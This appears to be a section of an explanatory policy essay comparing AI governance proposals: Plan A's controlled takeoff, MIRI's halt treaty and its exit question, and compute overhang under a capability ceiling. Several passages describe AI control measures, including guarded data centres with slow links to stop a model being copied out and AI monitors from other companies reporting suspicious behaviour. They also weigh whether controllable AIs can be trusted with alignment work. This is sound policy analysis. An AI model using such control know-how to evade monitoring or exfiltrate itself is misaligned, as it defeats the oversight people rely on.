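Some proposals would allow AI development to continue during the agreement, but more slowly and under supervision. Supporters call this a "controlled takeoff". The most detailed version is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, which presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, companies publish all their AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

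In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), both countries raise their limits on AI capabilities from the early 2030s, at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s, they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Developers don't need to be certain that these systems are aligned, because the systems are kept in guarded data centres. Connections out of the buildings are so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the systems do and report anything suspicious to people.

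The captive experts then do alignment research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could finish this work in ten years, but he thinks a billion honest, human-level AIs running at a hundred times human speed could plausibly do it in a few years. In the scenario, people become very sure around 2040 that the AIs are aligned. They then give the AIs final control of things like nuclear weapons, while elected leaders continue to set policy. Superintelligence comes later and has to meet a higher standard. It follows quickly in the scenario, but Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, would wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs said they needed that long.

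According to 80,000 Hours, the pause at expert level can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so Plan A's expected date is not a deadline. Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like its proposal will happen, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does.

Scher and colleagues doubt the central step, using AIs to solve alignment. AIs that are weak enough to control may not be capable enough to do it, while more capable ones may be too dangerous to use. Even if some level of ability is both safe and useful, developers might not recognize it. Plan A replies, in effect, that time is limited anyway. One of its authors estimates a 35 to 40 percent chance that the deal will collapse or lose much of its effect within five years. If the deal failed after three years of Plan A, the world would at least have three years of safety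 research by increasingly capable AIs, much more than a complete halt would have produced.

That author thinks a halt might be the better plan if deals were very unlikely to fail. In that case, the author would aim for superintelligence in roughly 30 to 100 years.

The group has since proposed smaller first steps. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that the United States might regulate its own companies before reaching an international deal. This would slow China too, since Chinese companies learn from American models. In November, Larsen and Dean proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that auditors check what share of its computing power each company uses to make AI more capable. In their example, the share falls from 64 percent to 19 percent, and the company uses most of the freed computing power to serve customers. They estimate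 that capping the share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an explosion of AI progress by about a year. They don't expect that to be enough, and would use the year to set up either Plan A or MIRI's halt.

### Whether MIRI's draft has an exit plan

Supporters of Plan A often complain that MIRI's treaty provides no way to end it. In the online discussion, a defender of the treaty replied that it creates an international body that can change the rules. This body could judge safety cases once researchers produced credible ones. The defender said that writing anything more specific now would be "pretty fake", because people will know far more by then.

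An advocate of Plan A answered that if the body started approving new AI, the world would more or less be following Plan A. The advocate mainly objected that MIRI's treaty would slow safety research by keeping researchers away from stronger models, so they might never produce the credible safety cases. The treaty's defender thought that a team could petition the body for more computing power to run a large experiment, and saw little difference between the plans beyond what their supporters hoped to do soon after stopping the race.

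The advocate also noticed that MIRI's argument is ambiguous about whether the world might need to halt for decades or definitely will. If alignment turns out to be easier, research during the halt could allow the halt to end much sooner, and a treaty that slowed that research would waste the chance.

MIRI's draft sets an end goal and names a body that could decide when it has been met, but it has no rule for making that decision and no detailed plan for producing the evidence. Plan A has a much better plan for producing evidence, provided its AIs are safe to use. But it would also need a rule for deciding when to move from expert-level AI to superintelligence, and it can't yet provide a reliable one either. The complaint that MIRI lacks an exit plan is therefore partly right, but it isn't a decisive reason to prefer Plan A.

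### What builds up under a ceiling

Lifting a limit could be dangerous even if it were done for good reasons. Chips and ideas may accumulate while large training runs are illegal, and developers could use them all at once when the limit is lifted. Researchers call this an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it.

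Suppose that MIRI's ceiling lasts ten years, algorithms improve at a quarter of the historical pace and the number of chips stays the same. Algorithms would become

3<sup>10 ÷ 4</sup> ≈ 16 times

as efficient. If the ceiling then disappeared, a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be worth as much as one of 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today. If the world also had ten times as many chips, the figure would be 8 × 10<sup>28</sup>. Meanwhile, the best new models that anyone had studied would have used at most 10<sup>24</sup>.

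The calculation assumes that companies can catch up immediately. AI Impacts contrasts two simple models of a company that stops for two years and then resumes. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and the company returns to that curve immediately. In the other, the company continues at its old pace and stays two years behind. The actual effect is somewhere between the two, but nobody knows where.

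If a training run in 2018 as large as GPT-4's would have produced a model nearly as good as GPT-4, then computing power matters most and catching up would be quick. Developers in 2018 already had the transformer, but they would probably have wasted a lot of the computation because they hadn't yet learned how to balance a model's size against its data.

There are other reasons to expect a slower return. Developers learn from each large run, so a team would do better on a run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP if it had done one of 10<sup>27</sup> a year earlier. AI progress also brings in money, staff and tools that speed up further progress, and companies would lose some of these during a pause. The historical evidence is poor, because no other technology seems to have had a similar input that grew for years until an outside rule stopped the growth.

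An overhang is also harmless as long as the limits hold. It becomes dangerous if they end suddenly, which could happen if a treaty expired, a court struck down a national law or a government panicked about a rival's progress. Two years of progress in a day would be much worse than the same progress spread over two years, because safety researchers learn most when they can study systems close to the dangerous level. After a sudden jump, systems would be past that level before researchers had learned much.

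If the regime ends as planned, the obvious way to avoid a sudden jump is to raise the ceiling gradually. AI Impacts also suggests safety checks on large runs that would continue afterwards. Finke's fixed term would need something similar, or year five could bring the jump that the treaty was supposed to prevent. But a gradual schedule would not help if the deal collapsed, because nobody would follow it.

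Protecting against a collapse requires either keeping the stock of chips small, as MIRI's draft would, or destroying the new chips in time, as Plan A would try to do.

A reader of Plan A suggested the more drastic remedy of destroying a large share of existing AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a secret project with 100,000 chips. Plan A's legal data centres would be far larger than such a project. If governments had destroyed their chips instead, the secret project might be far ahead of everyone else, who would need years to rebuild their factories before they could respond.
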